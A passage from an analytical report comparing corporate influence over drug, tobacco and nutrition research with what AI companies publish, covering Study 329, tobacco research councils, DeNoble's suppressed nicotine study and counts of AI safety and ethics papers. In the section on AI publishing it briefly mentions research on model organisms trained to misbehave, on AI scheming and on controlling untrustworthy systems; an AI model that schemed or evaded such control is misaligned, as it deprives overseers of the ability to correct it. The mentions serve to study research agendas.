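Their own figures for how well the drugs worked matched those in the company's full report. Nobody needed to falsify a number to produce the 2001 paper. Comparing the paper with the original plan revealed the problem, which an outsider who only recalculated the company's figures would have missed.

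The company also coded suicidal thoughts and behaviour as "emotional lability", a term that most readers would take to mean mood swings. Le Noury and colleagues recoded the events without knowing which drug each patient had taken, and reported a clinically significant increase in suicidal thoughts and behaviour with paroxetine. Their findings on harms are less conclusive than those on effectiveness. They ran no statistical tests on harms, and they examined the full records of only 93 patients because GSK allowed access to the roughly 77,000 pages only through a slow remote connection.

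The critics had interests of their own. One had testified for people suing GSK over paroxetine, and Le Noury and colleagues disclosed that a law firm had paid another to analyse company documents in a case about Study 329. They made their data available so that others could check the work. GSK maintained that the 2001 article "accurately reflects the honestly-held views of the clinical investigator authors". That may well be true, but the investigators' sincerity is not evidence that the drug works.

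Correction took much longer than the research. In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included unlawfully promoting Paxil for adolescents, along with allegations that it had helped prepare a misleading article about the trial. The journal put no warning on the article until 30 September 2025, about three weeks after a lawyer sued its owner and publisher (Retraction Watch, *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher*, 2025). The warning, called an expression of concern, does not describe the concerns. By then other papers had cited the article 451 times. A judge has since dismissed the lawsuit, which sought to force a retraction (Retraction Watch, *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’*).

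Critics re-examined Study 329 because they already suspected it, so it cannot show how common such reports are. But the case illustrates that even a careful reader of the published article could have discovered little without the original plan and the patient data.

### What happened when trials had to register

Registering a trial means recording its existence and the main outcome it measures in a public database, ideally before it begins. This should make it harder to hide a failed trial or switch to a more flattering outcome. The US registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. Leading medical journals began to require registration in 2005, and a US law followed in 2007.

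*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, were registered before publication.

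Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than the main one. If researchers had been free to choose the main outcome after seeing the results, about half the later trials could have looked successful, much like the earlier group. This fits the idea that registration stopped researchers from picking their best result.

Kaplan and Irvin say their design can't show that registration caused the fall. They ruled out some other explanations, such as a switch from placebos to tougher comparisons, since about 60% of trials used placebos in both periods. But ordinary heart care improved, which left new drugs less room to help, and the institute became more involved in running its trials. The timing also weakens the case for registration, because 18 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before the registry opened, so many of them probably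 registered when they were already under way.

We can also learn little about sponsorship from the fall, because a public agency was the main funder throughout. If registration caused the fall, publicly funded scientists had also been picking favourable outcomes. Companies contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, and nearly all of those found no benefit. A company's contribution evidently does not guarantee a favourable result, at least when a public body oversees the trial and the researchers have declared the main outcome in advance.

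In Oostrom's data, which bear more directly on sponsors, the advantage drugs had in their makers' own trials was significantly smaller after 2005 than before. It was also smaller in registered trials than in unregistered ones, but that difference was only borderline significant, and just 12% of the trials in the sample were registered. Registered trials were also about ten years more recent on average, and attitudes to openness and the rules on reporting results changed over that time. Oostrom therefore calls the evidence for an effect of registration suggestive. Turner and colleagues' finding that faithful reporting increased has the same weakness, because it also rests on comparing an earlier period with a later one.

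Registration also works only if people follow the rules and somebody checks that they do. Oostrom had results for 23% of 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010. The 2007 law allows fines for failing to report results, but by the time Turner and colleagues wrote, the US government had left more than $5 billion in fines uncollected.

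## What tobacco and nutrition research show, and how far the comparison with AI holds

Researchers could check drug companies' publications against the regulator's records. They had no similar way to check tobacco companies' research until whistleblowers leaked internal files and lawsuits forced the release of millions more. The files show deliberate control of research on a scale that nobody has documented in AI. In nutrition, companies pay for much of the research, but the overall evidence that funding affects results is weaker than in medicine, and historians dispute the best-known scandal.

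### Reviews of passive smoking

By 1986 both the US Surgeon General and the National Academy of Sciences had concluded that breathing other people's smoke causes disease. The risk to any one person is small, which made the conclusion easier to dispute. A large European study later found 16% more lung cancer among non-smokers married to smokers.

*Why review articles on the health effects of passive smoking reach different conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews published from 1980 to 1995. Authors with ties to the tobacco industry wrote 31 of them, and 29 of those (94%) concluded that passive smoking was harmless. Only 10 of the other 75 (13%) reached that conclusion.

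The odds of concluding "no harm" were 29 to 2 (94%) for authors with tobacco industry ties and 10 to 65 (13%) for the rest. After Barnes and Bero adjusted for each article's quality, topic, year and peer review, the odds were 88 times higher for authors with ties (95% confidence interval 16 to 477). A BMJ news item, *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* (1998), reported this as "88 times more likely", a common mistake that treats a ratio of odds as a ratio of probabilities. The unadjusted percentages differ by a factor of about seven, which is still far above the ratio of about 1.3 for sponsored drug studies.

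As with drug trials, differences in quality did not explain the pattern. Reviews require more judgement than trials do, because the author decides which studies count and how much. An AI company makes similar judgements in a system card when it weighs many tests to reach an overall view of the risk.

The figures don't show that money changed anyone's mind, because the industry could have recruited people who already doubted the danger (industrial selection). Barnes and Bero also defined a tie broadly enough to include taking part in an industry-sponsored event. But three quarters of the articles didn't disclose who had funded them, so few readers at the time could have noticed the pattern.

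Tobacco companies also tried to change what counted as evidence. Martin McKee, a professor of public health, gives an example in the National Academies workshop record *Example of Funder Influence on Health Research* (2023). The industry secretly funded epidemiologists, many of whom didn't know where the money came from, and got them to agree to a code of good practice. The code advised discounting any relative risk below 2, meaning any exposure that less than doubled a person's risk. Studies of passive smoking typically found a relative risk of about 1.3. A rule like this can exclude evidence of a real harm without changing any study's results. AI developers face a similar temptation when they set their own thresholds for how dangerous a model must be before they act.

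### A research council that steered the questions

In 1954, on the advice of the public relations executive John W. Hill, the heads of the largest US tobacco companies set up a research committee, later called the Council for Tobacco Research. They said publicly that it would fund independent work on whether smoking caused lung cancer. Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* quotes a 1978 memo in which a tobacco company's chief lawyer recalled that the committee had been "organized as a public relations effort".

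The council had a board of respected scientists to review applications, but some of the money bypassed them. From 1966 the industry's lawyers made many of the funding decisions. Between 1972 and 1991 the council spent at least $14.6 million on "special projects", which according to the memo were partly meant to find scientists who could testify for the industry. Law firms also paid for research directly, including work on how genes, stress and low-protein diets affect health. Some of this research may have been sound, but it drew attention to causes of illness other than smoking. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995), a study of leaked documents, found that scientific merit played little part in choosing the industry's outside projects.

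Tobacco companies founded a second body, the Center for Indoor Air Research, in 1988. From 1989 to 1993 the centre gave $11.2 million to projects reviewed by a board of scientists, and 70% of those projects studied indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke. It gave another $4.0 million to projects reviewed by tobacco executives. Almost two thirds of these concerned passive smoking, and most measured how much smoke people breathed in rather than whether it made them ill. The scientists' review was probably genuine, but the executives steered the funding by keeping most of the research on passive smoking under their own review.

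Philip Morris also had a laboratory in Germany, which it bought in 1970 through a Swiss company to hide the connection. McKee and his colleagues found records of more than 800 studies that the laboratory did between 1981 and 1989 on the smoke that drifts off a burning cigarette. More than 100 animal studies showing that this smoke was often more toxic than what a smoker inhales were never published. Over 95% of the laboratory's work was for Philip Morris or the Swiss company, yet only 16% of its 53 publications mentioned tobacco. In 1990 Philip Morris learned that it might not be able to keep the laboratory's work secret, and from then until 1998, 63% of the publications concerned tobacco. The timing suggests that the laboratory changed what it published because its work might become public, although McKee suspects that a few papers reporting harm were an attempt to regain credibility.

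A legal settlement closed both research bodies in 1998. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* recounts how a US federal judge found in 2006 that the companies had conspired for decades with the council's help, and barred them from re-creating the council. The judge drew on 14,000 documents and testimony from more than 200 witnesses, and an appeals court largely upheld the ruling, according to JURIST's *DC Circuit affirms Phillip Morris case giving major victory for plaintiffs* (2009). No court has examined AI companies' research in comparable detail.

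### The nicotine laboratory at Philip Morris

The closest parallel to an AI company's researchers is a small group of psychologists at Philip Morris. In 1980 the company hired Victor DeNoble to set up a laboratory in Richmond, Virginia. It wanted a nicotine substitute that would have the same effect on the brain but put less strain on the heart. DeNoble took the job because he thought he could help make cigarettes safer.

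*Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble, II, Ph.D*, prepared for the US government's lawsuit against the tobacco companies, describes an experiment in which DeNoble and his colleague Paul Mele gave rats two levers, one of which sent nicotine into a vein. The rats pressed that lever more often and kept pressing it. They stopped taking nicotine when they also received a drug that blocks its effects in the brain, but not when they received one that blocks its effects only in the rest of the body. Government scientists used the same basic test to judge whether people were likely to abuse a drug.

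In the autumn of 1982 DeNoble submitted a paper on this to the company's publication reviewers, who included research managers and the legal department in New York. The company approved it in January 1983, and the journal *Psychopharmacology* accepted it after peer review. In July, two months before it was due to appear, managers told him to withdraw it. They also stopped him from presenting the work at a conference and refused to let him and Mele publish a study showing that rats develop tolerance to nicotine.

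The only study that managers encouraged DeNoble to publish found that rats behaved no differently after they stopped receiving nicotine. An internal memo called this result "most important for PM and the industry", because it suggested that nicotine did not cause physical dependence. The same few people did all these studies in the same laboratory, so differences in competence can hardly explain why the company treated the studies so differently.

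In January 1984 the company told the group to expand. On 5 April a manager praised DeNoble's work, then ordered him to stop every experiment and kill the animals. DeNoble testified that he was told to stop because the research conflicted with the industry's position in court.

DeNoble had signed a confidentiality agreement with no end date. In 1985 the company refused him permission to publish, but the next year he and Mele sent two papers to *Psychopharmacology* anyway. A company lawyer threatened action. One paper had already gone to press, but they withdrew the other, on nicotine, for the second time. When DeNoble testified, about twenty years after the laboratory closed, no journal had published the nicotine paper.

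Los Angeles Times' *Nicotine Study Suppressed, Waxman Says* (1994) reports that Philip Morris denied suppressing anything. The company said that employees in virtually all industries need approval to publish, and that DeNoble had published five papers based on his nicotine research there. But the journal's former editor said that the company had forced the withdrawal, according to Deseret News' *Firm forced withdrawal of '83 study on nicotine*. The five papers don't rule out suppression, because a company can approve most of a scientist's work and block the part that threatens it. Someone who only counted DeNoble's publications would have seen a productive researcher and no sign of a problem.

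It is less clear how much the public lost, though the paper was probably a solid advance and not a revelation. Jack Henningfield, a government expert on addiction who had trained alongside DeNoble and read a draft, said the withdrawal had set the field back at least six years. In *Joint Defendants' Written Direct Examination of Peter P. Rowell, Ph.D*, Rowell testified that tobacco companies' documents gave no sign that the companies knew of nicotine's addictive properties before these were reported in published research. Rowell, a pharmacologist, had earned about $175,000 from work on tobacco lawsuits by the end of 2004. DeNoble acknowledged at least three earlier papers on rats taking nicotine, but considered his test cleaner because it didn't use food to get the rats started. He also testified that the test alone could not prove nicotine addictive, although the Deseret News reported that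 his group had concluded it was.

Most of the conditions DeNoble worked under would be familiar to a researcher at a frontier AI developer. The company owned the data, lawyers helped review publications, and he remained bound by confidentiality after he left. His case shows that a company's approval to publish can give little assurance if managers can reverse it, even after independent reviewers have accepted the paper.

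The Philip Morris case also qualifies a common argument for in-house research, that companies want to know about dangers so they can sell a better product. The company did want a safer cigarette and paid for four years of good research towards one, but by DeNoble's account it ended the research when the findings became a liability in court. An AI company could likewise become less interested in fixing its models if its research began to help people suing it.

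DeNoble accepted that companies may delay papers to protect a product, for instance while they apply for patents. He objected that his results stayed secret "simply because the company didn't like what it said". An outsider who knows only that a paper wasn't published can't tell which reason applied.

### Who pays for nutrition research

Food companies fund a large share of research on diet. At the National Academies workshop, Laura Schmidt, a professor of health policy, cited an estimate that in 2009 the US government spent about $1.5 billion on nutrition research and the food industry spent about $60 billion.

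*Relationship between Funding Source and Conclusion among Nutrition-Related Scientific Articles* (Lesser, Ebbeling and colleagues, 2007) examined 206 articles on soft drinks, juice and milk, of which 111 declared their funding. The people who classified the conclusions did not know who had funded each article. Among experiments in which researchers changed what people drank, none of those funded entirely by industry reached an unfavourable conclusion, compared with 37% of those without industry money. Across all types of article, the odds of a favourable rather than an unfavourable conclusion were 7.6 times as high with full industry funding as with none. The confidence interval ran from 1.3 to 46, so the direction of the association is much more certain than its size.

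A later review, *Association of Industry Sponsorship With Outcomes of Nutrition Studies* (Chartres, Fabbri and Bero, 2016), found a smaller effect. It identified 12 reports that had compared sponsored and unsponsored research, and combined eight of them. Sponsored studies were 1.31 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion, with a confidence interval from 0.99 to 1.72. The interval just includes 1, so the result was not statistically significant. But the estimate is close to the one for drugs, so this is not evidence that food companies' money has no effect. The review had too little evidence to say whether sponsorship affected the results as well as the conclusions.

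The gap between industry-funded and other studies is much larger on some narrower questions. Schmidt cited two analyses of research on whether sugary drinks raise the risk of diabetes. In one analysis, industry-funded studies were 33 times as likely as others to find no increase, and in the other they were 57 times as likely. These large gaps are compatible with the weak average if sponsorship matters most when a study tests whether the sponsor's main product is harmful. The same may be true of AI companies. Most of their papers do not threaten their sales, so an average over all of them could look reassuring even if the few that matter most were badly skewed.

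Coca-Cola's case shows how incomplete voluntary disclosure can be. Researchers identified 389 articles from studies the company had sponsored, and Schmidt said most of them blamed obesity on inactivity. After press criticism, the company published a list of the research it funded, but a later analysis found that the list covered only about 5% of that research.

### The sugar industry and the 1967 review

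*Sugar Industry and Coronary Heart Disease Research* (Kearns, Schmidt and Glantz, 2016) uses old letters to reconstruct the most famous case in nutrition. In the 1960s an American trade group, the Sugar Research Foundation, paid nutritionists at Harvard $6,500, or about $50,000 in 2016 money, for a review of research on diet and heart disease. The group set the review's objective, supplied articles for it and saw drafts. The review appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1967 without mentioning the payment. It played down the evidence against sugar and recommended changing the fat in people's diets instead.

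In *Was there ever really a "sugar conspiracy"?*, the historians Johns and Oppenheimer (2018) argued that many newspapers exaggerated when they reported this as a plot that had misled the world about sugar for decades. Industry funding was normal at the time, and the journal did not require authors to declare conflicts of interest until 1984. The Harvard researchers already had scientific reasons to suspect fat, as did many scientists the sugar industry had not paid. Johns and Oppenheimer warned that stories of conspiracy can distort the past to serve present-day causes.

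Both papers can be largely right. A sponsor that sets a review's aim and reads the drafts has too much influence over it, whatever the customs of the day, and readers should have known about it. But Kearns, Schmidt and Glantz had no direct evidence that the sugar industry wrote or changed the text, and we can't tell from the letters what the Harvard researchers would have concluded without the money. The evidence that this one review changed the direction of a whole field is also thin. People who find a damaging email about an AI company's research will be similarly tempted to treat proof that the company influenced a paper as proof that it influenced a consensus.

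### Bias in a good cause

Researchers can also distort evidence because they think it serves a good cause. Cope and Allison (2010) called this "white hat bias" and examined how later papers described two trials aimed at reducing young people's consumption of sugary drinks. The trials had mixed results, but about two thirds of the papers citing one of them, and more than four fifths of those citing the other, made the results sound stronger than they were. Cope and Allison also found signs that independent researchers had left unwelcome studies of sugary drinks unpublished, but no such signs in industry-funded research.

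Cope and Allison disclosed money from food and drink companies, so their argument suited their funders. That is a reason to check it, which anyone can do by comparing the trials with the papers that cite them. Critics of industry have interests too. The American Cancer Society, which campaigns against smoking, supported Bero's research on tobacco.

White hat bias can affect AI researchers both outside and inside companies, so outsiders are not always neutral and company research does not always lean towards reassurance. An academic who has built a reputation on criticising AI companies may be slow to publish a result that clears them. Many safety researchers inside the companies took their jobs because they fear AI could cause a catastrophe, and that fear may lead them to overstate a worrying result. Their shares in the company and loyalty to it may have the opposite effect, but there is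 no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out.

### Comparing AI with drugs, tobacco and food

Critics often compare technology companies with tobacco companies, as Abdalla and Abdalla did when writing about technology companies' grants to academics. The comparison is more accurate in some respects than in others.

| | Drugs | Tobacco | Food | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an agreed measure of harm? | Mostly: deaths and recorded side effects | Yes: deaths, cancer and heart disease | Partly: illness is measurable, but diets are hard to record | Only for some harms |
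| Must researchers register studies? | Yes, for most trials | Not when the companies did the research described here | For trials on people, mainly under journals' rules | No general requirement |
| Can outsiders test the product? | Yes, at great expense | Yes | Yes | Released models, yes; unreleased ones only with permission |
| Who holds the data? | Companies, but regulators receive trial results | Companies held laboratory results; outsiders could collect health data | Outsiders can collect most of it | Companies hold records of use and internal tests |
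| Does the product have large benefits? | Often | No | Food in general, yes; sugary drinks, few | Yes |
| Do employees warn in public? | Some, often through whistleblower lawsuits | Very few, mostly after leaving | Few known cases | Yes, including some current staff |

The tobacco case is most informative about a company's control over its own staff, because the rules that bound DeNoble resemble those at AI companies. The research councils show that a company can fund respectable science while steering it away from awkward questions.

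Outside researchers are in one way worse placed to study AI than they were to study tobacco. Epidemiologists could link passive smoking to lung cancer by studying smokers' families, without needing anything from tobacco companies. Researchers studying how chatbots affect users often need records that only the developer has. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare the position of technology companies to a world in which only oil companies had data on how fossil fuels affect the climate. That comparison is too strong for released models, since anyone can question a released chatbot thousands of times and publish the answers. It is more accurate for effects on users and for unreleased models.

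The comparison with tobacco is misleading about companies' motives. Cigarettes kill people and have no large benefit, and no tobacco company found a way to make them safe. An AI company that discovers its chatbot gives bad medical advice can often fix the fault and make the product more valuable. It therefore has more reason than a tobacco company to look for problems, at least those it can afford to fix.

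It is also harder to say which findings an AI company would welcome. Barnes and Bero could sort reviews by whether they found passive smoking harmful, because it was clear which answer the industry wanted. A report that a new model is dangerously good at hacking might hurt its developer by delaying the release, or help by impressing investors. Researchers repeating the tobacco studies for AI would first have to decide which results count as favourable, and they would probably disagree about many safety papers.

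The clearest difference between tobacco and AI companies is in what their employees say publicly. In 1994 tobacco companies still denied that nicotine was addictive, and DeNoble first testified about his work that April, ten years after his laboratory closed. Carlsmith, by contrast, published his fears about human extinction as he joined Anthropic, and staff at AI companies have told reporters about their alarm over unreleased models. An AI company would probably find it harder to hide a result like DeNoble's for ten years, provided enough of its staff knew about it. Philip Morris kept the number who knew small by letting only directors, more senior managers and some executives in New York get copies of DeNoble's reports, and by forbidding him for the first two years to discuss the experiments with other scientists in the building.

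## What AI companies publish on and what they leave out

Researchers can look for agenda bias without access to a company's files by counting what it publishes on each topic. Such counts show that AI companies publish a good deal on safety, but mostly about how to train and test models and much less about how models affect the people who use them. Universities also publish little on effects on users, which weakens the case that working for a company explains the gap. The clearest change over time is that, since 2022, developers have written less about bias and environmental impact in the reports they release with new models.

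### More on safety, less on ethics

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six leading American universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, then used keywords followed by a language model to pick out 1,178 on safety and reliability. They also used a language model to sort these into eight topics based on their titles and abstracts. They credited each institution in proportion to its share of a paper's authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

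Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. The six universities published more of these papers in total, but the companies' papers were cited far more. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for this work than any of the universities. Researchers often take their next question from papers they cite, so a skew in what companies study could spread to other researchers' work.

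The companies concentrated on alignment and testing. Strauss and colleagues overstate the case when they write that only academics now pay attention to ethics and bias in generative AI. The model that classified the papers could give each one only one topic, so it may have put a method for making a chatbot less prejudiced under alignment. It did put several papers on sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them, under alignment and other headings.

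*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse. Of these, 39% were about better ways to train models on human judgements, 24% about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), 13% about robustness to unusual inputs, and 11% about tests for dangerous capabilities. Only one paper was about "model organisms", models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour.

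Delaney and colleagues found no papers on the risks of AI systems interacting with each other. But Google DeepMind had a team working on such interactions and had published a set of tests for cooperation between systems. The search missed this work for reasons such as a title that lacked the right keywords or a first author from outside the company. A coding error had also left relevant papers out of an earlier version of the study. The study included only 80 papers, so missing a few can make it look as though companies aren't working on a topic.

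*The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (Ahmed, Das and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict the finding that companies give safety a larger share of their papers. It covers peer-reviewed papers published from 2010 to 2022 by companies with at least one AI patent. Of the 519 companies that had published any AI research, 34.5% had published something on responsible AI. The 100 companies with the most AI papers published less on it, relative to their other AI research, than 100 leading universities did. Google, IBM and Microsoft were exceptions, with rates like those of elite universities. Company researchers helped write half of the 50 most-cited papers from the three main responsible-AI conferences.

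The two studies can both be right because they count different things. Ahmed and colleagues trained their software to identify responsible AI research using papers from conferences on ethics and fairness, so it would probably miss a technical paper on alignment. If a company moved its researchers from fairness to alignment, Ahmed and colleagues' measure would fall while Strauss and colleagues' stayed about the same.

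Ahmed and colleagues also compared the topics of 391 responsible-AI papers written entirely by company researchers with those of 10,408 written entirely at universities. The company papers had relatively more on explaining a model's decisions, improving its accuracy and measuring fairness mathematically, and less on human rights, the environment and moral questions. In *Do Chatbots Walk the Talk of Responsible AI?*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) found a similar preference in technical reports from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, where "safety" and "safe" appeared 184 times and "human rights" never did. These counts are weak evidence, since technical reports mainly explain how a model works.

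### Universities neglect users too

Strauss and colleagues claim that companies severely neglect the risks of AI in use. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-risk uses and problems such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Universities largely share this neglect, since only 6% of their papers covered these topics.

Medicine, misinformation and finance account for the gap between companies and universities. Together they made up about 1.7% of company papers and 4.0% of university papers. The other five topics combined made up a slightly larger share of company papers (2.9%) than of university papers (2.2%), mainly because of work on accuracy, which includes hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots make with confidence.

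These percentages are rough because Strauss and colleagues found the papers by searching titles and abstracts for particular words. For medicine they list "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so the search could easily have missed a paper about diagnosing patients. They also searched all the papers on generative AI, and their model classed only about a quarter of the medical ones as safety research. The 4% therefore measures how often companies write about a high-risk use, not how often they study its dangers. It also leaves out the tests in system cards.

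*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) gives a newer and broader count, using language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Safety grew from 0.5% of papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when it overtook ethics (6.0%). Of the 2,182 safety papers, 0.8% used evidence from systems that people were using and 1.1% included studies of people, compared with 4.8% and 10.5% of ethics papers. Part of this difference arises because Silva classifies most work on social bias as ethics.

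Silva's count shows that safety researchers seldom study AI in use, but it doesn't separate company researchers from academics, so it can't show whether companies do this less than universities. Companies may have helped cause the shortage, either because academics copied the methods of much-cited company papers (a form of industrial selection) or because companies hold the records that academics would need. Or researchers everywhere may prefer automated tests because they are quicker and cheaper than studying people.

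### What developers report about new models

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers released with new models, and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. It scored the coverage of seven social impacts from 0 to 3, where 0 meant no coverage, 1 a vague mention, 2 a concrete result, and 3 enough detail to understand how the developer got the result. The scores measure only how fully the impacts were reported, so a high score doesn't mean that the test was good or the model harmless.

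First-party reporting averaged 0.77 and third-party reporting 2.64. This comparison is unfair to developers because Reuel and colleagues found the third-party studies by searching for each topic, so a paper about bias had plenty to report on bias. Developers' reports scored zero for every topic they left out.

Among the frontier developers, Google averaged 1.30, Meta 1.18, OpenAI 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51. Hugging Face, which employs three of the researchers, scored 0.43, so they evidently didn't favor their own company. In release reports, universities scored only a little higher than companies (0.77 against 0.56), and non-profit developers scored no higher. Thin reporting therefore seems common among people describing their own models, whether or not they work for a company.

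Combining Reuel and colleagues' quarterly scores gives these yearly averages for release reports:

| Topic | 2022 (17 models) | 2023 (38) | 2024 (74) | 2025, to September (47) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Environmental costs | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
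| Privacy | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Financial costs | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Working conditions of data labellers and moderators | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Reporting on environmental impact fell furthest. Reporting on bias also fell but partly recovered, from an average of 0.3 in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.1 in the third, though only 11 models came out in the third quarter. New developers that have never reported much may account for some of the decline, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines within Meta, Google and Anthropic. Meta reported its bias tests in detail for models up to Llama 2 but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent one.

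Developers have become less open about other matters too. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores them out of 100 on how much they disclose. HaystackID's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps* reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that developers disclosed least about areas such as how people use their models.

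Reuel and colleagues asked ten people at companies and non-profit developers why reporting had declined. One said that bias was not a priority and that the developer played it down because of the political climate. The same person said evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said the environment had become a sensitive subject and companies "don't want to make themselves look bad". Others gave more innocent reasons, including a lack of staff and of good tests for many of the topics. Ten interviews are too few to show how common each reason is, but there is some reason to believe the unflattering ones, since the interviewees had little incentive to invent them about their own industry.

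### Four explanations

Companies' commercial interests, their researchers' beliefs, their comparative advantage and their fear of lawsuits could each explain part of this pattern.

Commercial interest best explains the fall in environmental reporting. Developers had published such figures before, so they knew how to, and the interviews suggest they stopped partly out of concern for their reputations. They may also have stopped because energy figures can help competitors estimate how much computing a model took.

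But commercial interest doesn't always discourage research on a product's faults. Delaney and colleagues point out that training on human feedback began as a safety technique and also made chatbots more helpful. Hallucinations are embarrassing, yet companies devoted about twice as large a share of their papers to them and other errors as universities did. We would expect this if companies prefer to study faults they can fix to improve the product. Such a company would do a lot of real safety research and still avoid questions whose answers could only cost it money.

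Researchers' own beliefs could produce a similar agenda without any pressure from managers. Strauss and colleagues partly blame the idea that AI could cause a catastrophe, which leads researchers to treat the model as the danger and pay less attention to how people use it. Delaney and colleagues note that reducing large-scale risks was an important motive for founding Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI.

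Safety and ethics researchers also mostly write separately. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) found that only 9.5% of 6,442 papers used keywords from both fields. A company that hires mainly safety researchers will therefore publish little on ethics even if it lets them study whatever they like.

Researchers' beliefs can also lead them to do work that goes against their company's interests. Anthropic's researchers pioneered model organisms, although Delaney and colleagues saw little commercial benefit in that work and some reputational risk. Ahmed and Jia (2024), in *Human Capital's Role in Corporate Adoption of Socially Responsible Practices*, studied more than 8,700 companies and argue that competition for AI scientists pushes companies to commit to responsible-AI principles.

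Fear of catastrophe doesn't fully explain what companies publish and leave out, though. Only 28 of Silva's 2,182 safety papers were mainly about scheming by AI systems, keeping untrustworthy systems under control, dangerous capabilities or biological risks. Interpretability and alignment research may help prevent catastrophes indirectly, as many researchers would argue, but fear of catastrophe can't explain why a developer would stop reporting a model's emissions.

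Companies and universities may also be dividing the work sensibly. Companies have unreleased models and more computing power, and Ahmed and colleagues note that some faults, such as toxic language, may only appear in large models. Universities have medical schools, philosophers and lawyers, which could explain why they publish relatively more on medicine and moral questions. Deng and colleagues found that people doing responsible-AI work in industry often lack training for it, which would also steer companies towards technical subjects. However, companies decide whom to hire and train, so a shortage of ethics expertise is partly their own choice.

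In the research they published by March 2025, companies made little use of their largest advantage, their records of how people use chatbots. Comparative advantage implies that companies with these records should lead research on how chatbots affect users. However, only about six company papers and sixteen university papers, or 0.4% of each group's output, covered persuasion, sycophancy and similar behaviour. None of these papers covered addiction or the relationships people form with chatbots.

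Fear of lawsuits could be one reason for these omissions. Delaney and colleagues warn that if something goes wrong, a company is more likely to be found negligent if it can be shown to have known how its product might be unsafe. According to DeNoble, Philip Morris closed his laboratory out of a similar concern. Strauss and colleagues add that detailed usage records can reveal bias, privacy leaks or manipulation, which companies don't want to publicize.

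But legal risk doesn't explain every gap. Nearly 30 lawsuits accused AI developers of infringing copyright, and the companies published only about two papers on copyright. The universities had much less to fear from those lawsuits, yet they published only about three, out of more than twice as many papers.

Researchers' beliefs and the division of labour probably explain much of the companies' preference for alignment and testing, since many academics share that preference. Commercial and legal interests better explain why developers stopped reporting things they used to report, and perhaps why they have published so little about their users. These explanations are judgements about motives, because none of these studies observed how a company chose its topics.

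Universities are also an imperfect benchmark. Some academics depend on companies for money or data, and nobody has established what share of research each topic deserves. Companies may be wrong to neglect a subject even if universities neglect it too.

### Studies that never appear

A count of published papers can't show whether a company never studied a question or studied it and didn't publish the results. Companies can have good reasons to withhold research. Delaney and colleagues mention keeping safeguards secret from people who want to defeat them, protecting methods that would help competitors, and not wanting the trouble of writing a paper. Because counts miss unpublished work, they also considered companies' incentives. They predicted that companies would continue to publish little on model organisms, multi-agent risks and "safety by design", which means building systems that are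 safe from the outset, for instance with mathematical proofs.

Withholding papers on other subjects can also make a company look more committed to safety than it is. If a company writes 100 papers, 10 of them about safety, and publishes them all, safety's share is 10%. Withholding 50 of the others for competitive reasons would raise that share to 20% without any new safety research. Strauss and colleagues found signs that several institutions published fewer papers on generative AI in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind, where publication rules have tightened. Withholding could explain some of the companies' lead over universities in the share of papers on safety. To find out, researchers would need to know which studies each company started, as well as which it published.

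## Company money and data access in outside research

Academic research is a good check on company research only if the academics are independent. Many who study AI have taken company grants, worked at a company or written papers with its staff. Estimates of the share with such ties range from about a tenth to nearly all, mainly because researchers define ties differently. None of these estimates shows that ties changed anyone's findings. AI safety research outside companies also relies heavily on one philanthropic funder, and one of its founders was an early investor in Anthropic.

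### Professors who study AI ethics

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) compares technology companies' support for universities with tobacco companies' support. Its title alludes to Project Whitecoat, a tobacco industry scheme to recruit scientists. The paper lists four things that tobacco companies gained from funding academics and looks for equivalents in the technology industry.

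| What the companies gain | Tobacco | Technology |
|---|---|---|
| A responsible image | The industry's side showed jurors a list of universities that its research council had supported | Google, Microsoft and others founded the Partnership on AI; the human rights group Access Now left, having seen no change in the companies' attitudes |
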